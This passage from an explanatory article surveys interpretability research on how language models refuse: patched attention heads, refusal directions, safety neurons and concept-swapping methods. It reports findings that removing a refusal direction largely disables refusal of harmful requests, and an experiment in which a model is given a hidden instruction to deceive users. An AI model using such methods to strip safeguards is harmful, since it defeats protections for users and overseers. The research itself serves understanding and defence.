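A reader of the post asked whether the model would stop refusing once the patch was removed. Arditi and Obeso tested this informally. They gave the unpatched model a conversation that already contained its refusal to explain how to make a pie, followed by a message objecting that pies are harmless. They report that it generally kept refusing. In their example, it apologised and said it could not give instructions for a pie high in calories, sugar or unhealthy fats, but it partly gave way by offering tips for a healthy pie.

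The patch affected this second turn only through the words of the first reply. The model computed all its activations afresh from the transcript, as it would have if a person had typed the refusal. The follow-up is therefore evidence about how Llama 2 responds to a refusal already in the conversation, and it provides little information about the six heads. It also suggests that one mistaken refusal can lead to another, although Arditi and Obeso report only one example and no comparison with a conversation that lacks the first refusal.

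### Sufficient, but not necessary

The model still strongly refused harmful requests when Arditi and Obeso intervened on the same six heads. They conclude that other pathways can also trigger refusal, so the heads are sufficient but not necessary for refusal.

There were two good reasons to expect this. First, Arditi and Obeso chose the heads for their effect at a single position, but a harmful word can also influence the reply through other positions. Second, they found that the six heads' outputs differ between harmful and harmless prompts in similar ways, so other heads below the threshold may well carry much the same signal.

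Calling the heads "sufficient" also needs qualification, because they caused an explicit refusal only at twice their normal strength. A personal blog post, *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, suggests that heads selected in this way can be much weaker in other models. Its author applied the same 0.005 threshold to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and found 11 heads. Adding the heads' contribution to the residual stream did not induce refusals in the 2-billion-parameter model, and did so in the 9-billion-parameter model only when multiplied by more than 26. Adding the full difference between harmful and harmless activations induced refusals in both models, so most of the usable signal in Gemma 2 apparently lay outside the selected heads.

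### A gate and its amplifiers

The Llama 2 experiments treat the six heads as a group, so they don't show whether some depend on others. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) proposes that an early "gate" head responds to sensitive content and starts the process, and that later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal towards refusal. This single-author preprint analyses three models in depth and screens nine more, using 120 pairs of prompts per model.

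Frank uses two collections of prompts. The political collection pairs questions on 15 topics sensitive in China with similar questions about other countries. For example, it pairs "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" with the same question about the Berlin Wall. The safety collection pairs harmful requests, mostly from HarmBench, a standard test set, with harmless requests of similar structure. Frank used the political prompts to identify the gate in Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 1,152 heads.

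Qwen3-8B rarely refuses those prompts. Automated judges counted 9 refusals in 120, 8 of them about Tiananmen. That count may be too low, since two people who labelled replies from a separate run marked 22 and 44 as refusals. Even the higher figure is well under half. On most of these prompts, the sensitive wording changed what the model said without making it refuse. The Qwen gate may therefore reflect how the model handles politically sensitive topics more than refusal itself.

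Frank's test for a gate doesn't count refusals either. It measures how improbable the model finds the reply to the control prompt (the harmless or less sensitive one). Let L(p) be the loss on that reply when it follows prompt p, with s for the sensitive prompt and c for the control. Frank swaps one head's outputs between the two runs at every prompt position they share, and calculates:

gap = L(s) − L(c)

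necessity = [L(s) − L(s, with the head's outputs from c)] / gap

sufficiency = [L(c, with the head's outputs from s) − L(c)] / gap

The numerators and the gap are averages over all the pairs. In an invented example, the reply about the Berlin Wall has a loss of 1 after its own prompt and 3 after the Tiananmen prompt, so the gap is 2. If swapping one head in the Tiananmen run lowers the loss from 3 to 2.9, that head's necessity is 5%. A head is "necessary" in this sense if it accounts for some of the gap, even if the model would still refuse without it.

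Swapping every head would have taken a lot of compute, so Frank first ran two screens. The first measured how much each head's output directly favours refusal over the control answer. The second weakened a direction associated with sensitive content in each head and measured the effect on the loss. Frank then swapped the ten heads that ranked highest on the second screen. Of these, the proposed gate, in layer 17, had the strongest combination of necessity and sufficiency. It ranked only 292nd of the 1,152 heads for direct contribution to the output, so a search for the largest direct contributors to refusal would have missed it.

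Attention patterns also fit the proposal. On the political prompts, the gate attends mainly to the sensitive word, while on the controls it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers mostly attend to formatting tokens and may pick up information that earlier heads have moved there.

| Model | Layer of proposed gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
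| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

### Tiny effects with tiny p-values

In Qwen, copying the gate's output from the sensitive run into the control run moves the control run only about one three-hundredth of the way towards the sensitive run. Frank reports a p-value of about 0.0001, which can make the component seem powerful despite this small effect.

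To calculate the p-value, Frank multiplied the head's average necessity by its average sufficiency, then randomly flipped the signs of the effects for each pair 10,000 times to see how large a product chance alone would give. No random product was as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 draws can give, and the effect is unlikely to be noise. But with 120 pairs, an effect can be consistent enough to pass this test and still be far too small to change a reply. The calculation also compares the gate with only nine other heads, so a stronger head may exist among the 1,142 that Frank didn't swap.

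A knockout test provides better evidence for the proposed order. Frank set the gate's output to zero and measured how much later heads still contributed to refusal. In Qwen3-8B, five of the six later heads contributed less. Removing any head disturbs the network somewhat, so Frank also removed ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, using 20 of the pairs. Removing the gate weakened the later heads by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for the random heads. The most disruptive random head weakened them by 7.7%. The gate had the largest effect, but with only ten random heads for comparison, a randomly chosen head would also rank first about one time in eleven.

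In each of the three models, one later head contributed more to refusal, rather than less, after the gate was removed. In Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, this was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier. Its increase doesn't fit a simple chain from gate to amplifier. The head may be compensating for the loss, as backup components do in other networks, or it may get its input from somewhere else.

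In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs also contributed to refusal, supplying about 23% of the direct contribution across the varied political prompts and about 61% on prompts that were all about one topic.

### From internal scores to replies

These measurements don't establish that the gate changes what a model writes. Human raters judged 32 of 33 Phi-4-mini replies to harmful requests to be refusals after an intervention on the gate alone, and 8 of 33 after an intervention on ten heads across several layers. As in Llama 2, the head that Frank singled out was not necessary for refusal, and control was spread over many heads.

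The closest counterpart to the pie experiment used prompts written in a simple cipher, which the models mostly treated as puzzles to decode. An automated check found no refusals among Phi-4-mini's 120 replies. When Frank copied the gate's output from the plain version of each prompt into the last token of the enciphered one, the check found 58. Nobody verified these labels by hand, but the result suggests that a single head at its normal strength can cause a refusal in this model. However, the enciphered prompts were not harmless. Later layers may have partly decoded them, which would have brought the model closer to refusing than a request for a pie would, even without the patch.

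The same experiment failed in Qwen3-8B, where copying either the gate or ten heads produced no refusals. The automated check had counted only nine refusals of the plain versions, so there was little refusal to transfer. The results from the two models, together with sufficiency scores ten times as high for the Phi gate as for the Qwen gate, give some reason to think that a single head matters more in Phi-4-mini. However, the Phi experiment used prompts from the safety collection, while the Qwen experiment used prompts from the political one.

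### Larger models

Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families. The table gives the necessity of the head that scored highest when swapped, that head's depth in the network, and the largest reduction in loss per token from weakening a sensitivity-related direction in any one head.

| Models | Necessity | Depth of swapped head | Largest effect of weakening one head |
|---|---|---|---|
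| Gemma-2, 2B to 9B | 8.4% to 1.9% | 50% to 90% | 1.015 to 0.129 |
| Phi-4, 3.8B to 14B | 3.4% to 2.6% | 33% to 79% | 1.422 to 0.083 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 1.1% to 3.2% | 47% to 88% | 0.137 to 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 2.4% to 1.3% | 89% to 99% | 0.906 to 0.016 |

Weakening one head had less effect in the larger model of every pair, by a factor of 1.3 to 57. This would make sense if larger models spread the work over more heads. Necessity also fell with size in three of the four pairs, but rose in Qwen3. It was still measurable at 72 billion parameters, which Frank takes as a sign that swapping heads remains informative when weakening them has less effect.

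It is less clear whether the larger models have gates. Their selected heads are much deeper, and the one in Qwen2.5-72B is in the last layer, where it has no later heads to trigger. Frank did not run the knockout test on these models and calls their heads candidates. The rule for choosing them didn't require any sufficiency, and one candidate in Llama-3.3-70B had a sufficiency slightly below zero. The evidence for a gate followed by amplifiers therefore comes only from the three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

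The choice of head also depends on the number of prompts. In a Llama model, the leading candidate changed from a head in layer 13 to one in layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120. Arditi and Obeso used only 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions. The heads they found recurred across templates, but that doesn't show whether they would recur for requests unrelated to making objects.

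### Single neurons

Researchers have also looked for the source of refusal and other safe behaviour in individual MLP neurons. A neuron here is one number in an MLP's intermediate layer that controls how much of a fixed vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) patched neurons between two versions of the same model instead of between two prompts. One version had learned to follow instructions, and the other had been trained further to prefer safe replies.

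Chen and colleagues ran both versions of the model on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed. They then gave both versions the same prompt, copied the top neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the other, and let the patched version choose the next token. They added that token to the prompt and repeated these steps until the reply was complete. Renewing the patch at every step can capture effects that develop over a long reply, which ordinary patching at one prompt position can miss. The comparison only makes sense if each neuron does the same job in both versions, so they used a training method that only rescales activations.

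The researchers report that patching about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the trained version's safety performance. This was 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2-7b, 4.4% in Mistral-7b and 2.9% in Gemma-7b. Patching the same number of random neurons, drawn in the same proportions from each layer, had no effect. The set of important neurons barely changed when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

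The 90% figure somewhat overstates the effect. Chen and colleagues scored replies with a model that gives safer replies lower scores. Gemma scored −8.2 before patching, −12.6 after it and −13.6 with full safety training. The patched score is 93% of the fully trained one, but the patch closed only 81% of the gap between the unpatched and fully trained models. On the same test, it closed at least 97% of the gap in Llama 2 and Mistral. On HarmBench, it closed between 71% and 82% of the gap in the three models. These are still large effects for so few neurons.

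A response with a low cost score is not necessarily a refusal, because the model may have answered the request harmlessly. Another experiment by Chen and colleagues is more relevant to over-refusal. They found that many neurons important for safety were also important for helpfulness, then patched about 15,000 shared neurons between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. Patching activations from the safety model into the helpfulness model made it safer but less helpful, and patching in the other direction had the opposite effect. They did not count refusals of harmless requests, so the model may have become less helpful in some other way.

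Later work supports the claim that relatively few neurons matter, but the reported shares differ. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* keeps the figure of about 5%, but it is a later version of the 2024 paper, not an independent check. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different detection method and put the share below 1%. It reports that tuning these neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model lowered the model's harmfulness score from 65.5 to 2.0. The two teams define and select safety neurons differently, so their percentages aren't estimates of the same quantity.

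Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNeuron*, cite the 2024 paper as evidence that removing 5% of a model's neurons can reduce its safety by as much as 90%. The main experiments in that paper instead restored safety by copying activations in, which is evidence of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues do report their own evidence of necessity, as safe responses collapsed without the neurons they had identified.

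The researchers then froze the safety neurons they had found, so that further safety training had to use the rest of the network. They repeated the search and training several times. The resulting models had additional safety neurons and depended less on the original ones. A small set of neurons can therefore be necessary for refusal after ordinary training but not after this kind of training.

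## Changing only part of an activation: refusal directions and single concepts

A copied activation carries everything the donor prompt evoked at one layer and position. An activation from a bomb request may contain the topic, an assessment of the request, the beginnings of a reply and details of grammar. Any of these could make the model refuse to help with a pie. Even a single head's output mixes several kinds of information. For a more precise test, researchers change an activation along one or two chosen directions and leave the rest unchanged.

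An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the difference. Suppose the first number tracks how close the model is to refusing, and the second tracks the topic. The activation is (−5, 4) in the pie run and (7, −3) in the bomb run. Over many prompts, the first number averages 6 for refused requests and −4 for accepted ones, a difference of 10.

| Change to the pie run | Result |
|---|---|
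| Copy the whole bomb activation | (7, −3) |
| Copy only the first number | (7, 4) |
| Add the average difference of 10 to the first number | (5, 4) |
| Set the first number to zero | (0, 4) |

Every change except the full copy leaves the model with a request about pies. Real activations are harder to work with because they contain thousands of numbers, and no single one stands for refusal. Researchers first have to find a direction, a weighted combination of all the numbers, that represents refusal as the first number does in this example.

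### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction by averaging. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions from four test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. For every layer and every template token after the instruction, they calculated

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

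This is the difference-in-means method. The harmful instructions may cover different topics, such as explosives and fraud, so much of what is specific to each topic averages out. Whatever the harmful instructions share and the harmless ones lack remains in r.

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens gives 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues kept one per model after testing the candidates on 32 more harmful instructions and 32 more harmless ones. They looked for a vector that made the model refuse harmless instructions when added, stopped it from refusing harmful ones when removed, and otherwise changed its behaviour as little as possible. The chosen vector, called the refusal direction, differs from the harmfulness direction, which researchers take from the last token of the instruction itself.

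To steer a model towards refusal, a researcher adds the vector to its activations:

h′ = h + αr

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the new one, and α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues used r at its full length (α = 1), which moves the activation by the average distance between harmful and harmless instructions at that layer. Other researchers first shrink r to a length of 1, so that α is the distance moved. An α of 60 in one paper is therefore not necessarily 60 times as strong as an α of 1 in another.

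The researchers added r at the layer it came from, at every token position. They tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. The unmodified models typically answered these, and adding r made them refuse. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally gave a list. With r added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and warned against trying poses without proper guidance.

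This reply closely resembles Llama 2's refusal to explain how to make a pie. But the pie run received an activation from one harmful request, while r is an average over 128 of them and is unlikely to contain anything about yoga. The model must have got the topic from the prompt and combined it with a general signal to refuse on grounds of harm. This is better evidence than a single patch provides that a refusal signal can work separately from the request that produced it.

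The experiment is weaker evidence of where a model normally forms that signal. Patching the bracket in Llama 2 changed one position, and later tokens had to pick up the change through attention. Arditi and colleagues changed every position, including those in the reply as the model wrote it, so the model did not have to carry the signal from one token to another. They also counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases.

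The vector r may also reflect more than harmfulness. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, so they may differ systematically in style, length or type of task. Averaging removes the peculiarities of single prompts but keeps these differences. Minimal pairs avoid much of this problem.

Arditi and colleagues also report that removing the direction largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and they conclude that the direction is both sufficient and necessary for refusal. The six heads in Llama 2 were sufficient but not necessary. These results are compatible because many heads and MLPs can add to the residual stream along the same direction. Changing a few heads leaves the other contributions in place, whereas changing the activation along that direction affects all of them.

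### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A request may leave out necessary information, ask for something the model can't do, or assume that it has a body or a childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used at least 32 prompts for each kind and an equal number of benign ones.

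The prompts came from four datasets. WildGuardMix supplied general safety refusals, and SorryBench supplied hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. CoCoNot supplied one set of safety refusals and four sets of other requests that a model should not simply carry out. XSTest supplied the last set, which contrasted harmless requests that sound dangerous with ordinary harmless ones.

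Joad and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Most pairs fell between these extremes.

| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes, both from SorryBench | 0.92 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) and help with crimes (SorryBench) | 0.72 |
| Safety and unsupported requests, both from CoCoNot | 0.69 |
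| Safety from WildGuardMix and safety from CoCoNot | 0.66 |
| Safety (WildGuardMix) and unsupported requests (CoCoNot) | 0.30 |
| Safety (WildGuardMix) and incomplete requests (CoCoNot) | 0.13 |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) and incomplete requests (CoCoNot) | −0.06 |

If all refusals used the same direction, these similarities would be close to 1, allowing for some error from the small samples. The value of 0.13 is hard to reconcile with a single direction. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so similarities of 0.6 or 0.7 show considerable overlap.

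Part of the variation probably comes from the datasets. The two safety directions in the table represent the same kind of refusal, yet their similarity is only 0.66. The CoCoNot safety direction is slightly closer to the direction for unsupported requests, which represents another kind of refusal but comes from the same dataset. Each dataset has its own style of prompt, and difference in means captures that style along with the reason for refusing. Finding 11 directions therefore doesn't establish that a model has 11 refusal mechanisms.

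The similarity between over-refusal and help with crimes is more informative because the XSTest requests are harmless, so actual harm can't explain it. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous apparently differ from ordinary harmless prompts in much the same way as requests for help with crimes do.

### Different directions with the same effect

Joad and colleagues next steered the models along each direction and tested them on 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful ones it answered, benign ones it refused, and benign ones it answered. The unsteered model therefore refused half of the benign prompts, far more than in ordinary use.

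Steering along any of the directions raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts together, until the model refused nearly everything. Directions from the CoCoNot categories unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. At the strengths Joad and colleagues tabulate, the direction derived from requests that treat the model as human still raised refusals of benign prompts from 50% to 97% in Gemma and to 85% in Llama. That direction has a similarity of only 0.23 with the WildGuardMix safety direction.

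Overlap with the safety direction can explain part of this, but probably not all. The researchers used unit-length directions and a strength of 100 for Gemma in this test. If the published similarity holds for Gemma, moving an activation 100 units along the "humanizing" direction also moves it 23 units along the safety direction. In an earlier search for the smallest steering strength that met their targets, Joad and colleagues chose 60 for Gemma. Since 23 is well below 60, the humanizing direction seems to have some effect of its own.

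The directions differed more in the refusals they produced. The humanizing direction produced refusals emphasizing that the model was not human. The direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the directions from indeterminate or unsupported requests produced statements that the task was impossible. SorryBench directions produced moral judgements and professional disclaimers, while those from WildGuardMix and XSTest produced warnings about safety, illegality or harm.

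The reasons Llama 2 and Gemma gave for refusing to discuss pies and yoga may therefore depend on both the recipient prompt and the activations the researchers added. If those activations had come from incomplete requests instead of harmful ones, the models might have asked for more details.

To find out why different directions act so similarly, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or latent, is inactive on most inputs. For each kind of refusal, the researchers looked for latents that were active more often on prompts the model should refuse than on the others:

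separation = (share of refusal prompts with the latent active) − (share of other prompts with it active)

They then averaged the vectors of the highest-scoring latents and steered the model with the average. The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones was nearly the same as before. A core group of latents recurred across the kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to a subject or style. The researchers propose that steering along any of the 11 directions activates the core group, which makes the model refuse, while the specialised latents determine how it words the refusal.

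Other evidence points to more structure than one direction can describe. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) grouped activations from 1,176 harmful and 1,176 benign prompts by similarity instead of averaging them. An activation joined the nearest existing group if it was close enough and otherwise started a new one. The chat version of Gemma-2-2B had 37 groups that contained only harmful prompts and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B had 91, although the two models had almost the same number of groups overall. Rumbelow also cites 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which refusal occupies several directions.

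All 91 of Llama's harmful groups could still lie on the same side of the benign ones, so that pushing a benign activation in one direction would move it towards all of them. The number of groups also depends on the distance threshold, because a stricter threshold splits the same activations into more groups. Grouping therefore shows differences among harmful prompts but doesn't rule out a common refusal signal.

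In every model tested, researchers could find one vector that made the model refuse harmless requests when they added it to its activations. This shows that the vector can control refusal, but not that it is the only one that can, or that it represents every reason for refusing. Methods that subtract a refusal direction to reduce over-refusal may therefore also change refusals that the researchers didn't intend to affect.

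### Specific dangers and unfamiliar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A difference in means represents a whole category of behaviour with one vector. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used much smaller units. They trained a second network to approximate the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a large dictionary of features. Like latents, these features are inactive on most inputs, and many have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features contributed to other features and to the reply, then changed some of them in the original model to check the connections.

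Haiku refused when asked to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. In the traced route, features for the danger of mixing those chemicals activated more general features for harmful requests, which then promoted features for refusal. Features for other specific dangers also fed into the general ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about specific dangers from ordinary text and that later training gathers them into a general feature for harmful requests.

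This route agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in Qwen3.5-4B, where different harmful words had distinct effects at their own positions and a common effect just before the reply. It also adds an intermediate step that a refusal direction would not reveal, because the average difference between harmful and harmless instructions could include the general harmful-request features, the refusal features or both, and adding it would induce refusals in every case.

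The study also includes a harmless question that the model declined for a different reason. Haiku answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, it said it could not find a record of him. Declining appears to be the default for such questions. Generic features for user-assistant conversations activate features for being unable to answer, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress these "unable to answer" features.

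Lindsey and colleagues tested this by keeping each question the same and changing only the features that indicate whether the model knows the answer. Weakening the "known answer" features in the run about Jordan, or adding features for an unfamiliar name, pushed Haiku towards declining a question it could answer. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the run about Batkin made Haiku answer by claiming that he played chess.

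The experiment shows that a model can decline a harmless question because a signal that normally lets it answer is missing. Researchers who only counted refusals could mistake this for oversensitivity to danger. In Joad and colleagues' table, the safety direction and the direction for unsupported requests have low similarity. This is consistent with the two causes of refusal being largely separate, although the table comes from different models and the categories don't match exactly.

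The feature method is limited because its dictionary only approximates the original network. The researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each traced route is also specific to one prompt. The interventions on familiarity are stronger evidence than the traced routes alone, because the researchers made them in the original model and observed the change in its answer.

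### Exchanging two concepts

Adding a vector leaves whatever was already in the activation. If we add "bomb" during the pie run, the activation contains both "pie" and "bomb", and the model may do something it wouldn't do for either alone. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., Anthropic, July 2026) describes a way to exchange one concept for another in a single step.

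The researchers first need a vector for each concept. For every layer, they measure how a small change in an activation affects the model's final-layer activations, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the table that turns final activations into logits gives one vector per token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce the word "spider" at some point. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such derivatives.

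Let the vectors for the two concepts be the columns of a matrix V. The exchange has two steps:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(Pc − c)

The first step uses V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, to calculate the two coordinates c. These are the amounts of each concept vector that together come closest to the activation h. In the second step, P swaps the two coordinates. The formula removes the old amounts and adds the swapped ones, leaving unchanged the part of the activation that the two vectors can't describe.

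As a two-dimensional example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0) and the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the activation is (3.6, 0.8).

- The coordinates are c = (3, 1), because 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8).
- Swapping them gives Pc = (1, 3), so Pc − c = (−2, 2).
- The change to the activation is −2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 1.6).
- The new activation is h′ = (3.6, 0.8) + (−0.8, 1.6) = (2.8, 2.4).

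The new activation contains one part "spider" and three parts "ant". If the activation had a third number, and both concept vectors had a zero there, the swap would not change that number.

The pseudoinverse matters because the vectors overlap. Taking the dot product of each concept's vector with the activation would be simpler, and gives 3.6 for "spider" and 2.8 for "ant". They differ by only 0.8 because a large amount of "spider" also raises the dot product for "ant". Swapping them as if they were coordinates would move the activation only 40% as far as it should.

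A swap also leaves the activation's length unchanged when the two concept vectors have the same length, as they do here (the squares of the activation's numbers add up to 13.6 before and after). Steering adds a vector, which can make an activation longer than any the model normally produces. But a swap does very little if both concepts are absent, because the two coordinates it exchanges are both near zero.

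Gurnee and colleagues used prompts that require the model to work out an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer was normally 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations at all token positions, it answered 6. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the swap must have changed the intermediate step.

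In 50 prompts of this kind, the swap made the expected new answer rank first in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth, which suggests that the model used the concept to calculate the answer.

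A further experiment applied the same swap to several questions. For example, swapping France for China should change the capital, language and continent the model gives. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never worked. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present, as expected from the formula.

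Exchanging a small part of an activation can change the answer more often than exchanging the rest. The researchers made a second representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations, then split it into a part that a few Jacobian-lens vectors could describe and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder.

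### Refusal as an untested case for the swap

The experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support the swap as a method for changing one concept at a time. None of them uses the swap to induce or correct a refusal, so they aren't evidence about how models refuse.

Two of their other results are more relevant here. In one, a user tells the model that they took Tylenol and that their pain is gone. At a token in the middle of the user's message, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "safe" and "maximum" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. For the corresponding base model, the lens showed only words about the local context, such as "pain". The chat model had assessed the dose before its turn began, but the researchers did not test whether changing that assessment would change the reply.

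The other result comes from a version of Haiku 4.5 trained to reflect on ethical principles. In one test, the model received a hidden instruction to deceive the user, and the best outcome was for it to refuse the instruction and reveal it. Training lowered the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and deleting a set of concept vectors related to ethics raised it to 0.23. These concepts therefore contributed to a kind of refusal, but the researchers deleted them instead of exchanging them and did not test ordinary refusals of users' requests.

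A direct test would keep the topic and exchange the concept "safe" for "dangerous" while the model reads a harmless request, since exchanging "pie" for "bomb" would only replace the request. If the model then refused to discuss pies and explained that they are dangerous, this would link its assessment of danger to the refusal more precisely than copying an activation from a bomb request does.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found that models don't use these concept vectors for everything. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while a model read questions about a Spanish passage, it reported the language as French and named a French author. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If safety training makes refusal similarly automatic, swapping "safe" for "dangerous" might have no effect even if the model assesses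 danger in some other form.

The basic method is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one vector per token, so it has a vector for a concept only if a single token names it. A phrase like "teddy bear" would need an extension. The researchers tried one that builds vectors for longer words and phrases from the passages leading up to them. It kept working as the number of tokens grew, but its readings were sometimes less reliable. An assessment such as "legal but unsuitable for a child" might still be hard to capture in any short phrase.

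### Replacing a component or deleting it

Deleting a component to find out what it does usually means setting it to zero, which may not be a neutral value. In the invented example at the start of this section, the refusal number averaged −4 for accepted requests and 6 for refused ones. Suppose the model refuses whenever the number is above −2, and it wrongly refuses "How do I kill the lights?", which scores 3. Setting the number to zero would still leave it above −2, so the model would still refuse.

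Deleting the component would set its number to zero, which is above −2, so the model would still refuse. Replacing the number with −4, the average for accepted requests, would correct the mistake. In the pie run, deletion would raise the number from −5 to 0 and cause a new refusal. A researcher who relied on deletion could wrongly conclude that the component had no role in the first refusal, or that removing a refusal signal causes refusals.

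Rumbelow cites a 2024 paper by Marshall and colleagues that describes refusal as an affine function. An affine function has a constant offset, so refusal depends on how far the activation lies from a reference point, which need not be zero. Deletion sets the activation's component along the refusal direction to zero, which can be the wrong value even if the direction is correct. How much this matters depends on the model, since in some models zero may lie on the accepting side.

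In Rumbelow's own experiment on two chat models, replacing the component characteristic of harmful prompts with its average value on benign ones changed responses to harmful requests far more than deleting it did. The effect also varied greatly between layers, and it was not largest at the layers where harmful and benign prompts were easiest to tell apart.

An offset would explain this result, but so might other mechanisms. Benign prompts may produce a positive signal to answer, much as a familiar name does in Haiku, so replacement would add that signal as well as remove the harmful component. Later layers might also rebuild a deleted component from other token positions, but less easily when a conflicting value has replaced it. Rumbelow tested requests that the models normally refuse, so the experiment doesn't show whether putting the harmful component into a benign run would induce refusals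 equally well.

Gurnee and colleagues found that deleting the same concept vector could have opposite effects in earlier and later layers. They gave a model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implied France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Deleting the "France" vector in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Deleting it in earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The model apparently needed the early representation to keep the word out of its answer.

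A representation of danger could similarly have two roles. A model might use it both to refuse and to recognise that a question about a dangerous subject is a request for safety advice and deserves an answer. Deleting it could then remove some refusals and cause others. Replacing it with a known value, one layer at a time, makes it easier to predict the reply under each explanation.

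## Judging a request harmful and refusing it

When a patch or an added vector makes a model refuse to discuss pies, it may have led the model to assess the request as harmful and so refuse it as it would a request about a bomb, or it may have only made refusal more likely without changing that assessment. We can't tell which from the reply, because models give reasons for induced refusals in either case. Arditi and Obeso's patch at the opening bracket left this question open.

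Separating a model's judgment of harm from its refusal requires harmful prompts that it answers or harmless prompts that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for such prompts in Llama-2-chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

### Grouping prompts at two positions

The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last template token. Both positions can hold information about the whole request. In Arditi and Obeso's prompt "Tell me how to make a pie.", the instruction ends with the full stop, and the bracket they patched lies between that full stop and the last template token.

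Zhao and colleagues began with prompts that the models handled correctly, which were harmful prompts they refused and harmless prompts they answered. At each layer and position, they averaged the activations of each group to find its centre. They then scored other prompts by cosine similarity:

s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless prompts)

An activation h with a similarity of 0.8 to the centre of the refused harmful prompts and 0.6 to the centre of the accepted harmless ones scores 0.2. The score is positive when h is closer to the harmful centre and negative when it is closer to the harmless one.

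The two centres differ in both harmfulness and outcome, so they can't show which of these an activation reflects. To separate the two, the researchers used the models' mistakes. A harmful prompt that the model answered should score above zero if activations at a position reflect harmfulness, and below zero if they reflect refusal. The reverse is true for a harmless prompt that the model refused. The table shows which centre each kind of mistake was closer to on average.

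| Kind of mistake | Last instruction token | Last template token |
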